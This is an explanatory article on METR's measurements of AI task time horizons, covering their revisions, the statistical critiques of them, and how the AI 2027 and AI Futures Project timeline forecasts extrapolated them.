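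The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI works on them, and AI systems usually finish much faster than people do. The 50% is a success rate across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

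### The trend and its revisions

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems released from 2019 onwards on about 170 tasks. They found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading system, had a horizon of about an hour.

In January 2026 METR released a revised task set, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). With the new set, METR estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023. The rounded horizons for leading systems in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) show the quicker pace.

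| System | Released | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to show where it would fail. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

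METR posted its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the AI systems did worse where the work needed judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR had the systems design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

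### Whose tasks and whose time

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* had criticised the realism of the tasks well before this update. It lists differences from real work that METR itself had described: a program must be able to score every task, no task involves other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. METR also rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8.

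Witkin credits METR with admitting this but thinks it was less open about its human testers, whom he calls an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". Four attempts per task is a small sample. The testers also lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the same job every day, so their times are probably too long. Naam mentions estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If every task's time were ten times too long, the true horizon would be 13 months behind the chart at four months per doubling, but the slope would be the same.

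Soon after the first release, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They rejected METR's use of human time as the measure of a task's difficulty. A task can take a person all day because it involves a lot of typing, or a few seconds because people have good eyesight. They did praise the care METR took with its problems. One of these, a program for matching payments across time zones and currencies, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. But they thought METR's publicity had dropped the careful qualifications in its technical report.

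METR's own findings partly support the critics. Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the 2025 paper, described its limitations in a note for METR nine months later. He reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and guessed that the leading systems had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee. On a separate set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI had found no link between what a job paid and how often its AI succeeded, a result Kwa could not explain.

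Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's own tasks was for 26 AI systems and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rose steadily with length except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. A small improvement in an AI could therefore raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold gain, would take a much larger improvement.

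The easy stretch does not explain the recent speed-up. Most of it lies between GPT-4 and o1, when horizons doubled every 6.3 months, and they grew faster afterwards. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons grew exponentially.

### Fourteen tasks

Even a chart with 228 tasks can depend on very few of them. In late 2025 the AI researcher Shashwat Goel pointed out that only 14 tasks in METR's original set were between one and four hours long, the range that contained most of that year's leading horizons. If a system has an even chance on each of 14 tasks, luck alone will typically shift its success rate by 13 percentage points. On a curve with a β of 0.6, that is equivalent to changing the horizon by a factor of 2.5. METR's fit also uses the shorter and longer tasks, which reduces the error. Even so, Kwa put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and said he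 had no idea whether the true horizon of one leading system was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

METR's March 2026 review of its modelling shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a company could train on them. Leaving them out changed most systems' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of public research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on them 86% to 100% of the time, while its predecessor had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thought the scores were genuine.

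The review followed an error in METR's own fit. The software had been penalising steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, and the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%. The review then tried other defensible choices, with these results for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 or systems like it:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
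|---|---|
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | From 12 hours to 9 |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Use only private tasks | 40% lower |
| Treat all tasks over 8 hours as 8 hours long | 10–15% lower |
| Correct for random error in the human times | Roughly 25–40% lower, very uncertain |

The first row is odd because giving a system extra successes shortens its horizon. This happens because a logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. With a 12-hour horizon and a β of 1.2, it predicts about one failure in 2,700 attempts at a one-minute task. Real systems fail such tasks more often, so the fitted β is 0.6, which predicts about one failure in 50. The shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% one.

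Nearly every change in the table lowers the 50% horizon, so 12 hours is towards the high end of what a reasonable analyst might report. Using only private tasks and correcting for random error lowers the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. These corrections affect older systems less, so they also reduce the recent growth rate. A rise from o1's 40 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes in 14 months is a doubling every 4.7 months, while a rise to 12 hours is a doubling every 3.4 months. Both doubling times are shorter than the original seven months.

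### What METR still defends

Kwa concedes a great deal about individual horizons but stands by the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months. He also stands by 2030 as the date this slope implies for a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month.

He argues that the chart covers such a wide range that moderate errors hardly matter. If GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, reaching 12 hours took 14.4 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, the true number would be 13.4, and the average doubling time would be only 7% longer. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which found doubling times stable to within 10%, supports his argument.

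The argument is weaker for recent growth. Only 4.2 doublings separate o1 from Claude Opus 4.6, so the same error would lengthen the doubling time between them from 3.4 months to 4.4. An error is also likely here, because METR lacks human times for most of its longer tasks. Kwa says a colleague, Tom Cunningham, pointed out that METR could therefore have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler argues that if METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. Only METR has the data to check whether it assigned tasks this way.

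### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. One of the two methods behind its forecast extrapolated METR's horizons until they were long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of the best programmers at an AI company. The forecasters gave some weight to a plain exponential and substantial weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

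As with the power function that Nagy's team fitted to computing, infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time. If the first takes six months, the total is

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

After five years, the time horizon is infinite.

| Doublings | Growth in the horizon | Time if every doubling takes 6 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
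| 10 | About 1,000-fold | 60 months | 39 months |
| 20 | About a million-fold | 120 months | 53 months |
| 50 | About 10^15-fold | 300 months | 59.7 months |

The forecasters chose a faster-than-exponential curve because later doublings of task length may require fewer new skills. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one with few new skills, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks might require several. An AI that could do everything a person can would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite even though its abilities were not. Kwa calls this a good argument that growth will become faster than exponential at some point, but it doesn't show when that will happen or how sharp the change will be.

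The shape of the horizon curve is also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. An upward bend in the curve might mean that AI is improving faster, or only that long tasks differ less in difficulty than their lengths suggest.

Another problem with the curve is that the starting point hardly affects the date it predicts. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes today, it reaches a one-month horizon in 38 months. Starting from 15 seconds, 60 times shorter, would only delay that to 48 months. If the horizon instead doubled every six months, the same change would move the date from 56 months away to 92. The faster curve would reach any horizon within 60 months even if today's AI could do only tasks that take a person a few nanoseconds. The choice of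 this curve therefore largely determines the date, and METR's measurements add little.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique after reading the forecast's code. He objected that the forecasters had picked the 10% by judgement instead of fitting their faster curve to METR's data, and that the resulting curve did not match the past well.

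In the version that starts with a six-month doubling in early 2025, each earlier doubling takes longer, so the curve has only about 7.5 doublings in the previous six years. METR's seven-month trend has more than ten, so the curve would put AI's horizon in 2019 about seven times too high. A shorter first doubling reduces the mismatch because more doublings fit into the same years, about nine if the first takes 4.5 months.

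titotal then fitted other curves to METR's points and told six different stories about them. In some, the recent speed-up continued or intensified, and in others it faded. All six ran reasonably close to the past data and then spread out enormously. The critique also found that a widely shared graph of the forecast showed a curve that the model did not in fact use.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days. They accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and poor explanations, promised to fix most of them and paid him a $500 bounty. But they did not think the critique overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also challenged critics to build something better.

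Both sides had a point, because the data neither ruled out the faster curve nor supported it. It was fair for the forecasters to include the curve, but the weight they gave it was a judgement that readers could easily mistake for a result. Giving it no weight would have produced a much later date from the same measurements.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model, in which time horizons depended on the computing power and research effort behind AI instead of on the date. The new model forecast full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did, mainly because the project assumed that AI would speed up AI research less in the meantime. But the model still had a setting for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Kwa noted that changing this setting alone could move the arrival of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2050, and that there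 was little data for choosing its value.

### From horizons to other series

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the forecast again, moving Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his to 4.5.

By August the forecasters trusted the series less. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about the faster-than-exponential curve. titotal had raised similar objections. The forecasters now preferred to extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at AI companies, and they also tried extrapolating company revenue.

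On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

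They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, an AI company would rather do without all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could hire the best researchers in the world. Kokotajlo had previously given this even odds of happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Their new dates come from several calculations:

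| What they extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

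None of these is METR's time horizon. Their agreement is also weaker than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from Anthropic or from reports by the staff of AI companies. In the last row, the model gave the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance, so it was probably wrong about something. Keeping only the runs that match the speed-up selects the model's most extreme settings without identifying the mistake. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model's dates became later. They described their search for the model's mistake as very preliminary.

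Outsiders can't check the central number. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that progress is speeding up but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he also complains that people treated one report as news when the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

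### What later results settled

Results since early 2025 have favoured the forecasters who expected faster growth. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She called her forecast much too conservative seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

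The three curves in the next table start at a horizon of one hour in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The third is an *AI 2027*-type curve whose first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Curve | February 2026 | December 2026 | February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.3 hours | 9 hours | 35 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 8 hours | 45 hours | 500 hours |
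| First doubling 4.5 months, each 10% shorter | 8 hours | 83 hours | 40,000 hours |

The seven-month curve's forecast for February 2026, 3.3 hours, was too low. It is below the whole confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 and below METR's corrected figure of 5 hours 20 minutes. The other two curves had the same forecast as each other for that month, so the result could not be used to tell whether doubling times were getting shorter or had settled at about four months. For February 2028, the curve with a constant four-month doubling time gives three working months, while the curve with shrinking doubling times gives about 20 working years.

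The curves should be easier to tell apart by now, but METR's old task set could not reliably measure horizons this long. Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best systems of November 2026 could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is nearer to the steady four-month curve. However, Todd based the estimate on Anthropic's index of AI ability instead of testing systems on long tasks, so it is weak evidence about the shape of the curve, and titotal's criticism still holds on this question.

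Adding more points to METR's chart can't answer the criticisms from Witkin or from Marcus and Davis either, because every point comes from the same kind of task. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train AI on them. Progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

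A better test is to measure horizons on different work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for AI agents on its own researchers' tasks. From March to October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates that at an 80% success rate, the horizon on this work is about 16 minutes, even after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Google's figure is about nine minutes. Horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer.

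Putting OpenAI's two pairs of success rates into METR's formula, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives a rough horizon for each month:

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

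At a 50% success rate, the horizon is far below METR's but growing almost as fast, which suggests that METR's tidy tasks don't fully explain its slope. At 80%, growth is nearly four times slower, which supports Naam's claim that reliable performance on real work is falling further behind the forecasts. The 80% figures are less certain, however, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

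METR has found that the 50% and 80% time horizons grow similarly on its own tasks, so it matters little which one a forecaster extends. The choice matters a great deal on OpenAI's tasks, where agents with a 50% horizon of a full working month would have an 80% horizon of only about 20 hours if β stayed at its October value.
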